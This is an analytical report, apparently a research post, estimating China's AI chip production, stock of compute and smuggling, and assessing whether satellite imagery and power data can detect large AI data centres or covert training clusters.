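- Stacks used up, including those lost in failed packages: 6.1 million ÷ 0.8 ≈ 7.6 million
- Stacks left: 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million
- 910Cs that these could still supply: 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000

The last number depends heavily on yield. If 90% of packages work, the remaining stockpile supplies about 410,000 chips, because fewer stacks have already been wasted and fewer will be wasted later. At 70%, it supplies only 150,000. The ceiling of 1.6 million chips from all 13 million stacks stays the same, because it already assumes perfect yield.

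### Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

Huawei also stockpiled logic dies. It obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two, so the two years' shipments contain between 2 million and 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of packages failed, Huawei would have used 2.5 million to 2.8 million dies. The TSMC stockpile alone could have supplied that many, so outsiders can infer very little from the shipments about how many dies SMIC can make. McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs in *China's AI Chip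 Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC was already making more dies than Huawei had memory for. If so, Huawei has spare dies it could turn into finished chips fairly quickly once it got more memory.

SMIC's capacity looks ample even with poor yields. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for advanced wafers at 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. A wafer fits roughly 80 of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, and in Epoch AI's illustration, a factory that gets 70% yield on a small phone chip would get only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre die. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, leaving 14 good dies per wafer, enough for seven 910Cs at two per chip. A third of SMIC's 2026 capacity, 20,000 wafers a month, would produce enough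 dies for about 1.7 million 910Cs a year.

Huawei has since made better use of each wafer by shrinking the dies. Its new Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the same defect rate, around 35% of them would work, and a wafer would supply about 25 chips instead of seven. Each 950 has only about half the speed of an H100, compared with roughly three quarters for the 910C, but the wafer provides more than twice as much computing power. An estimate of SMIC's maximum computing output based on the 910C would have been much too low.

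### How the memory forecast went wrong

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM and that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it could smuggle in more memory. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
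|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The forecast for Chinese HBM has held up well, since 240,000 is close to the bottom of SemiAnalysis's range. But chips with Chinese HBM make up less than a sixth of the total. Huawei got around the shortage mainly by designing a chip that probably uses LPDDR, a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT could already make in large numbers. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for processing users' prompts, a stage of inference that depends less on memory speed. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory and judged it unsuitable for leading models. They may be right about its usefulness, but the supply of HBM limits only the number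 of chips that use it.

The 1.5 million chips, equivalent to about 880,000 H100e, is an estimate, and half of it comes from a press report of how many 950PRs Huawei planned to ship. The figure for chips with Chinese HBM also depends heavily on timing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four. They are sensible for a new production line, but if CXMT had expanded early in the year, Huawei could have made several hundred thousand more chips.

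### Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's

McGuire tested how far Huawei could exceed expectations and still trail Nvidia. In his aggressive case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Their combined computing power would be about 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

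The test is less severe for 2025 than it looks, because SemiAnalysis had already put that year's shipments at 805,000 three months before McGuire described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate. He credits SemiAnalysis with a 2025 estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, which resembles its 2026 forecast for chips made with Chinese memory alone. His figure of 2 million for 2026 is somewhat above Epoch AI's 1.5 million.

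Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. It estimates that Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's, if the company also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it that year. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Huawei would also need enough logic dies and packaging capacity to use it all.

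These comparisons give good reason to doubt that Huawei will match Nvidia this decade. They are much less reassuring about a secret training run, which depends on the absolute number of chips. One million H100e would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 H100s. In one year, the smuggling scenario would give China about four times as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates the country can use today.

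### What could break the limits

An undiscovered stockpile of HBM would raise the limit on chip production most directly. With eight stacks per chip and 80% yield, every extra million stacks allows another 100,000 910Cs. Samsung's sales in December 2024 were legal and large, so analysts could find them afterwards. Smuggled memory is harder to count. Two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, reportedly supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached, which Chinese buyers wanted for the memory. Patel and colleagues exposed this trade and believe it then stopped, citing the companies' return to normal revenues. Epoch AI estimates the amount smuggled by assuming that unusually high revenue at the two companies came from HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

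An unknown factory is conceivable. Huawei is building its own chip factories through a network of affiliated companies. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. They cite reporting that these factories could together make more than SMIC in 2026. However, extra logic dies would add few chips while memory was scarce.

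China could make more HBM at known factories. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's total capacity to reach 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, nearly all of it for ordinary memory. They calculate that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its memory wafers. Twenty million stacks would be enough for 2 million 910Cs at 80% yield. When they wrote, CXMT did not yet have the equipment to convert its lines to HBM, and purchases of that equipment would probably be the best warning of a conversion. A satellite photograph would not show which kind of memory the factory was making.

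### ChinaTalk's national total

In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had supplied 904,000 H100e of chips they designed themselves. Huawei accounts for 701,000 of this, from about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba supplied 70,500, followed by Cambricon with 44,000, Hygon with 27,000 and Baidu with 26,000. Five smaller companies add about 37,000 in total. The count leaves out a few firms that have each shipped at least 10,000 chips but have not published specifications.

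Calling this computing power "domestic" is a little misleading, because many of the chips contain TSMC dies and Korean memory. The conversion to H100e is also uncertain. CSET lists versions of the 910B that perform 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 600,000 of them could be worth 170,000 to 243,000 H100e. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, which would make the 910Cs worth 390,000 H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's 499,000.

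Adding imports, smuggling and rentals gives the national total:

| Source of chips | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 million to 4.8 million** |

The total's interval matches the range from the sum of the four lines' low ends to the sum of their high ends. ChinaTalk's interval for smuggling matches the sums of its own components in the same way. If the errors on the four lines are independent, the total's interval narrows to roughly 2.2 million to 4 million.

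About 1.8 million H100e of the total is in China itself. This number is more useful for judging what a secret state programme could use, since such a programme would have good reason to avoid rented chips. Neither number excludes chips that have burned out.

### The demand count

ChinaTalk also published an estimate by a different analyst, who worked backwards from what China does with its chips. The two analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished, and the second estimate matched the supply count at 2.8 million H100e.

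He first estimated that inference for chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses would need about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips serving users are not always busy, so he divided by 55% to get an installed base of 431,000. For training, he started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised them by half in case of under-reporting, and estimated how many runs all of China's developers carry out, which gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, that requires about 128,000 H100e. Inference and training together require 558,000.

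To get from 558,000 to 2.8 million, he divided by 20%, his estimate of the share of China's total stock in use at any moment. He based it on conversations and on figures that others had proposed. His plausible range was 10% to 30%, which would give a total between 5.6 million and 1.9 million. The agreement between the two counts therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the Chinese state research institute CAICT, reports that workloads vary widely between AI data centres and points in particular to those that local governments built. This gives some support for low utilisation, but it is weak evidence for 20% specifically.

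The final division also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for users or for the next training run. If 20% is the share of all chips working at any time, he should have divided only the working chips by it. There are about 271,000 of those, made up of 237,000 for inference and an average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing them by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half his published total. The match with the supply count is therefore little reason to be more confident in 2.8 million.

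### What token volumes imply

Chinese officials publish another measure of demand, the number of tokens that AI models process. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. China's use reached 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). At the rate assumed in the demand count, about 0.8 million tokens an hour, one H100e processes 19.2 million a day. As a reader of ChinaTalk pointed out, 140 trillion a day would then require 7.3 million H100e. That is 31 times the demand count's figure for all inference and well above the top of the supply interval.

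The most likely explanation is that processing a token takes much less computing power than assumed in the count. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which each chip in a rack of Nvidia GB300s produced between 1,920 and 9,228 tokens a second, depending on the software. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100e, that is 2.8 million to 13 million tokens per H100e-hour. At those rates, processing 140 trillion tokens a day would take between 440,000 and 2.1 million H100e. Chinese chips would probably do worse than Nvidia's best rack, but many everyday requests go to smaller models that need less computing power.

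A spokesperson for the National Bureau of Statistics said the volume had risen to several hundred trillion tokens a day by July, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. China's stock of chips cannot have doubled in four months, so much of the increase must have come from greater efficiency or from chips that had been idle. Token volumes are evidence that the demand count missed much of the activity, but they cannot establish the number of chips even to within a factor of four.

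### Official capacity figures

China also publishes its total "intelligent computing" capacity. The National Data Administration put it at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. One PFLOPS is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and the report specifies 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 0.99 PFLOPS at that precision, so:

1,590,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

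The official total is close to ChinaTalk's supply count of 1.8 million H100e inside China, but the two don't cover quite the same chips. The official total may include old or weak processors that ChinaTalk ignored, and it may leave out chips that were smuggled or are still in storage. Without smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's figure would be about 1.4 million.

The industry ministry reports its own series in EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). It reported 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 (Huanqiu, *2025中国算力大会*, 2025) and 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026 (Lin and Zhang, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026). The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave a figure of 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS, for June 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The two 2026 figures differ by about 10%, which suggests that both use 16-bit arithmetic but cover somewhat different facilities.

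Taken at face value, the official figures show that capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 810,000 H100e, which seems to exceed the known supply. Huawei shipped roughly 550,000 H100e in the whole of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that another 480,000 were smuggled in that year, so half a year of both would provide only about 515,000. The figures for the two dates came from different agencies, which probably explains part of the gap. Data centres may also have switched on chips they had bought earlier, such as the H20s Nvidia sold until April. Estimates of smuggling or Chinese production may also be too low. The official figures are too coarse to show which of these explanations is right.

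The official total is not an upper bound on the number of hidden chips, because a government that wanted to conceal a cluster would leave it out of the statistics.

### The "6,000 times higher" headline

In April 2026 the ministry's figure was 1,882 EFLOPS, and newspapers compared it with the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), which The Star reprinted from the South China Morning Post, described the difference as a possible "dark pool" of computing power but acknowledged that the two measures are not directly comparable.

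The two totals differ in precision, since the Top500 measures speed on 64-bit arithmetic, which is far slower than the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI. The Star estimates that 1,882 exaflops would be between 120 and 230 by the Top500's standard, which alone reduces the ratio from 6,000 to roughly 400 to 700. The rest of the gap comes mostly from what each total covers. The ministry adds up the theoretical speed of AI hardware across the country, whereas the Top500 includes only individual machines whose owners submit a test result, and China had largely stopped submitting its best ones.

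Two months later, a supercomputer in Shenzhen called LineShine entered the Top500 list in first place at 2.198 exaflops, Fortune (2026) reported. China's Top500 total had been about 0.3 exaflops, so this entry would cut the ratio from 6,000 to about 750. LineShine shows that China can build a world-leading machine without telling the Top500. But the 1,882 exaflops were never hidden, because the ministry announced them at a press conference.

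### The total in late 2026

ChinaTalk's count mostly covers chips supplied by the end of 2025, so it is out of date. Three quarters of Huawei's estimated 2026 output would add 660,000 H100e by the end of September. Nine months of smuggling at Epoch AI's 2025 rate would add 360,000, and the H200s that reached the mainland add about 100,000. This raises the stock inside China from 1.8 million to about 2.9 million H100e. That total excludes new chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors and doesn't subtract chips that have failed.

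The ministry's figure for the end of September was 2,592 EFLOPS, according to TMTPost's *9月底中国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026). That converts to 2.6 million H100e, again about a tenth below the supply estimate. If Chinese companies still rent about 1 million H100e abroad, the total available to them is now close to 4 million. The range around that total is at least as wide as ChinaTalk's, because the smuggling and rental estimates have not improved since April.

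## Can satellites and power data reveal a large AI data centre?

A government worried about a secret Chinese training run would want to know where China's AI chips are. The chips are indoors, where satellites can't photograph them. But nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and they fail if that heat isn't removed. A large group of chips therefore needs cooling machinery, which analysts can often see and measure in satellite images.

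### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the processors, memory and networking equipment in its server also need power. When Epoch AI lacks figures for a particular server, it multiplies the chip's power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server. At that ratio, 100,000 H100s need about 122 megawatts (MW). The ratio is based on a newer Nvidia server, and H100 servers have somewhat higher overheads, so about 130 MW is a reasonable round figure.

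This is the IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch AI usually assumes that cooling and electrical losses add 20% to 40%, so the whole site would need 156 to 182 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

### Counting fans

To tell a data centre from other large buildings, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that a big building with only lorries and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, show land clearing and new buildings, but counting cooling fans requires commercial images at about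 30 centimetres per pixel.

The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the equipment can remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and uses it to estimate cooling capacity from the fans visible in the images. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW of cooling.

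Two formulas lead from cooling to chips:

**IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead**

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)**

The cooling overhead is above 1 because power supplies and lights give off heat too. The second formula requires knowing the type of chip, which an analyst cannot determine from a photograph of the roof.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei runs a large AI data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. Xataka, a Spanish technology site that covered the estimate, reports that Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units and concluded that four buildings could support 286 MW. The rest of the calculation draws on other kinds of evidence:

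| Step | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of four buildings | 286 MW | Satellite images and the cooling model |
| Buildings in operation | Three | Satellite images |
| Share of racks filled | About 76% | A reported figure for the surrounding district |
| IT power now | 170 MW | Calculated from the lines above |
| Chips | 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs | Estimates of Huawei's chip sales |
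| Computing power | 81,000 H100e | Chip specifications |

The occupancy rate has a large effect on the estimates. Multiplying 286 MW by 76% gives about 217 MW, which matches the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects once the fourth building opens, probably in December 2026. If Huawei has filled the three working buildings, they draw about 224 MW rather than 170 MW, and the campus holds about 107,000 H100e.

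The substation and backup generators provide a check on the cooling estimate. Xataka gives their capacities as 304 MW and 230 MW respectively. At 76% occupancy, four buildings with the usual overheads would need 259 to 302 MW, which the substation could just supply. The generators could not, but Epoch AI notes that operators of the largest sites increasingly install less backup capacity than their peak demand. These checks make it unlikely that the power estimate is wrong by a factor of two, though they can't distinguish 76% occupancy from, say, 65%.

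Images also help show when each building began operating. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. Epoch AI saw these above Building 1 in June 2025, 20 months after workers began clearing the land. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was rising, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

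No image identified the chips, so Epoch AI inferred them from Huawei's estimated sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. The 105,000 910Cs come to about 80,000 H100e, and the older 910Bs supply the rest. Because the chip count depends on assumptions about what Huawei makes and sells, it can't serve as independent evidence of Huawei's production. To get such evidence, an analyst would have to add up the power of all Huawei's sites and check whether it exceeded what the known chips could use.

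### How far the estimate could be wrong

How much heat a cooling unit removes depends on how hard it runs, and TechSpot reports that fan speed alone can change the capacity by as much as a factor of two. Epoch AI's errors have been smaller than that in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in two cases where it later learned the true cooling capacity, and where it had some other reference value, they were 77% to 118% of that value. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, which for Horinger means between about 121 and 238 MW.

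That may be a little optimistic for China. Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference values, so the close fit is partly a result of the adjustment, and most of the sites in its database are American. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can also cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's model once gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because analysts had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. They noticed the mistake because the number was absurd for a building of that size, and they would have had more trouble catching one that produced a believable number.

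The type of chip makes more difference than the cooling. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a campus in Hebei province with almost exactly the same IT power as Horinger and well under half the computing power. At the other extreme is Colossus 2 in Memphis, for which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives these figures as of August 2026:

| Site | Likely chips | IT power | H100e | Power per 100,000 H100e |
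|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 85 MW |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 210 MW |
| Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 528 MW |

With the same mix of chips as Colossus 2, Horinger's 170 MW could run 200,000 H100e. Huawei has little reason to fill its own data centre with Nvidia chips, so the range for Horinger is much narrower. At a secret site, the analyst would not know the owner and so would have no sales records to use. To set a cautious ceiling, the analyst would have to assume the most efficient chips the rival could have obtained, including smuggled Blackwells.

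According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI hardware researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that it is difficult to tell from satellite images how many chips a data centre has, what type they are, and how much power they use. Epoch AI's results are a fairly good rebuttal of the claim about power, but Heim and Pilz were right about the chips.

### How much of the world Epoch AI has surveyed

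Horinger is listed in an Epoch AI database that began with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 the database had grown to 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. An older figure of 15% probably measures the same share when the database covered far fewer sites. These percentages are shares of the computing power that Epoch AI believes chip companies have sold, not of the data centres that satellites can detect.

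The survey covers much less of China. Globaïa's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Horinger, Zhangbei and a campus in Ulanqab together hold about 236,000 H100e, or about 8% of the 2.9 million probably in the country. Most of the other 92% is unlikely to be secret, and much of it will be in ordinary commercial data centres that no public analyst has yet measured. But an outsider with only this survey could not tell if 100,000 H100e of the remainder were in a military cluster.

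Intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts, so their coverage is presumably much higher. Press reports suggest how much the public survey may be missing. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* cites a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data centre filled with Chinese chips and switched on part of it. If the gigawatt refers to IT power, the site would have nearly six times Horinger's current power once fully switched on.

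### Fast construction at Ulanqab

Satellites reveal data centres best during construction. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has at least two large AI campuses whose construction is visible in satellite images. The data-centre company VNET began clearing land for one of them in March 2024. In *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, Epoch AI estimates that the campus's first building was working by July 2025 and that four were working by December, with 221 MW between them. Epoch AI saw when each building was structurally complete and assumed that installing the equipment took three more months. It suspects that ByteDance owns and uses the chips but labels this speculative.

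The second campus, Galaxy, went up even faster. Satellite images from July 2025 show farmland and a small village on the site, according to an Al Jazeera investigation relayed by Lebanon24. Envision, a Chinese green-energy company, announced in August 2026 that it had commissioned the campus (Envision, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that SemiAnalysis visited in September and found that the first 120 MW had taken less than a year. That fits the typical building time in China, which Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) puts at 6 to 12 months, compared with 12 to 24 in the United States.

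At that speed, an analyst who checked a region once a year could miss the whole construction period. Sentinel-2 passes often enough to avoid this, but somebody has to look through images of a very large country, or train software to flag new clearings in them.

Power estimates can also show that an announcement is exaggerated. Envision says the Galaxy building can support up to a million AI chips. At Horinger each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power, and at that rate 120 MW could run about 80,000 chips. Al Jazeera put the first phase at about 200 MW, which would still run only about 133,000. Images have also contradicted a developer's claims elsewhere. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that workers had not finished the foundations earlier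 that month, and that the steel was only nearing completion around August.

### What announced sites cannot test

Construction of Huawei's campus began with an official ceremony. VNET announced a signing ceremony with the city government, and Envision issued a press release in English. In each case analysts knew roughly where to look and what they were looking at. The results therefore show that satellites can measure a data centre after someone has found it, but they are weak evidence about whether satellites can find one whose owner wants to keep it secret.

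Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, the news, other databases or social media. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are not well suited to finding data centres from scratch. But after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county, spotted a large clearing and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, it also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. These finds suggest that a systematic search could locate unconcealed data centres with standard designs, but a secret builder would avoid such designs.

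Documents can reveal a site before it appears in any image. In 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to trace plans for dozens of data centres in the western region of Xinjiang, which would have used about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). People familiar with US investigations doubted that any smuggling network could deliver so many. Those doubts are less persuasive now, because US officials then believed that only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China, and later estimates are far higher. Even so, the documents established only that companies wanted the chips. A military project would probably not publish tenders.

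### Old factories and borrowed power

The simplest way to disguise a data centre is to put it in an existing building. xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for Colossus 2 in March 2025, and SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that it had about 200 MW of cooling there by late August. Analysts watching for cleared land would have seen nothing unusual in the main building, and images of the site showed no substation or gas turbines. xAI had put turbines across the state border in Mississippi, but it had to keep the cooling at the warehouse, where SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers.

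A state could choose a better hiding place than a warehouse. An aluminium smelter can use several hundred megawatts, so its power lines and substation would attract no attention if chips replaced some of the furnaces. A coal power station has large cooling towers that release more than a gigawatt of heat for each gigawatt of electricity it produces. An extra 130 MW of heat would be hard to notice there, particularly if the operator reduced the station's output to compensate. An analyst could still look for new pipes, secure fences or unexplained deliveries, but these signs are much less distinctive than a row of chillers.

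Some data centres have little visible cooling even when no one has tried to hide it. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as newer chips produce more heat per rack, but a state that cared more about secrecy than cost could keep using it by spreading its chips over more floor space.

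### Underground and underwater

Putting a cluster in a mine or tunnel hides the building but doesn't get rid of the heat. A 100-day run at 130 MW releases about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules. The surrounding rock could absorb very little of that, because heat spreads only a few metres into it in 100 days. The operator would have to carry the heat away in air or water. If water were used and warmed by 10°C, it would have to flow at about three cubic metres a second, the flow of a small river.

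A large river or the sea could absorb that much heat without obvious effect. Fat Tail Daily's *Musk Looks Up. China Looks Down* (2026) reports that a data centre began operating ten metres underwater off Shanghai, beside a wind farm, in June 2026. Seawater cools the site, so it needs no cooling towers or chillers. Its first phase has 24 MW, about a fifth of what 100,000 H100s require, and the company plans to expand its undersea capacity to 500 MW. Nobody concealed this project, and repairing thousands of chips on the seabed would be awkward, but it shows that an operator can cool a medium-sized data centre without the equipment that Epoch AI counts. A tunnel beside a reservoir or the coast could use the same method and would be easier to maintain.

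Digging a new cavern would produce large amounts of broken rock and months of lorry traffic, both visible from above. Reusing an old mine or military tunnel would avoid most of this. If an underground site also had water cooling and an existing power supply, analysts might therefore be unable to use satellite images to set a useful upper limit on its computing capacity, and would have to rely on the chip count instead.

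### Making electricity on the site

A cluster with its own power supply may never appear in a grid operator's records, but the supply is often easy to see. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis site, when the company had permits for 15. Each turbine has a tall exhaust stack, and the rows are hard to mistake for anything else.

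Wind farms take up even more space. The farms that will supply Galaxy's first two phases have a capacity of 420 MW, according to Tom's Hardware, but over a year they will average only about 35% to 40% of that, or 147 to 168 MW, and the two phases need 240 MW. A cluster with 130 MW of IT power would need at least 370 MW of wind turbines to run on wind alone, plus batteries for calm days. Turbines are common in Inner Mongolia, so an analyst who saw them would not necessarily suspect a cluster. A small nuclear reactor or a private line from an existing power station would be less conspicuous.

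### Many small sites, and better chips

A state could also divide the chips among ordinary-looking data centres. Ten sites of 13 MW each could hold 100,000 H100s in total. Epoch AI warns that the many sites under 100 MW could together amount to a lot of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may be in existing buildings with no distinctive features. But chips so far apart would work together poorly on a single training run.

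Better chips make a given amount of computing power easier to hide because they use less electricity. A 100 MW site could hold about 77,000 H100s, or enough of the Blackwell chips used at Colossus 2 to match 118,000 H100s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has improved by about 34% a year. If that continued for three years, a 100 MW site could hold the equivalent of about 283,000 H100s.

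The largest clusters have nonetheless become more conspicuous, because their builders add chips faster than the chips improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of leading systems doubled about every 13 months. As chips improve, a secret programme could repeat a past frontier run at a smaller site each year, but it would need a larger site each year to stay at the frontier.

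China's own chips are harder to hide because they use more power for the same amount of computing. At Horinger's ratio, 100,000 H100e need about 210 MW. The next building there may be no more efficient, since Epoch AI projects that it will add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e. A covert cluster of smuggled Blackwells could be less than half the size of an Ascend cluster with the same computing capacity, which gives a secret programme a reason to claim the smuggled chips first.

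### Heat images and electricity records

A thermal camera measures how warm a surface is, and it works at night. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data centre is running and what cooling it has. A foreign government can't count on flying drones over Inner Mongolia, but it can use satellites with thermal sensors, which produce coarser images. These images could help distinguish a working building from an empty shell or a decoy. They are less useful for estimating its power use, because evaporative cooling towers release much of their heat as water vapour. A tower can therefore remove a lot of heat while its surface stays only slightly warm.

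Electricity records would give a better measurement. In Memphis the local utility published the location of two substations serving xAI and later stated how much power each supplied. The Federation of American Scientists used this information to check its reading of the images. Chinese utilities are unlikely to publish such details, and national statistics are far too coarse to reveal a single site. Caixin Global cites a forecast that China's data centres will use 700 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, or 5.3% of national consumption. A site with 100,000 H100s would use about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, around 0.01% of national consumption. Only readings from the local substation would reveal it, and getting those would probably take a spy, a hacker or an inspection agreement.

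Even perfect power records would not establish what the chips were doing. A long training run tends to draw steady power day and night, with brief dips when the system saves its progress, while the power used to serve chatbot users rises and falls with the time of day. This difference is a useful clue, but an operator can easily hide it by running other jobs in quiet hours. Data centres also rarely run at full capacity, and Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts average use at 60% to 80%.

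If the buildings at Horinger are linked and their chips reach 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the whole campus could perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days, nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4.

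## Could a frontier training run stay secret?

A state that wants to train a frontier model in secret can build a covert cluster or hide the run in a data centre that outsiders already know about. A covert cluster has to escape notice for as long as it exists, whereas the hidden run only has to look like ordinary work for a few months.

### Hidden chips under a future agreement

The best-known estimate for covert clusters comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree near the end of the decade to slow AI down and to check on each other. The group recommends this plan. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors give something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

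A supplement to the scenario estimates how many chips China could keep out of such an agreement. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year beforehand, and that both the diversion and US enforcement are competent. Its 80% interval for the amount China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with a median of about 1.5 million H100e. If the remaining probability splits evenly, there is about a one in ten chance of more than 1.4%.

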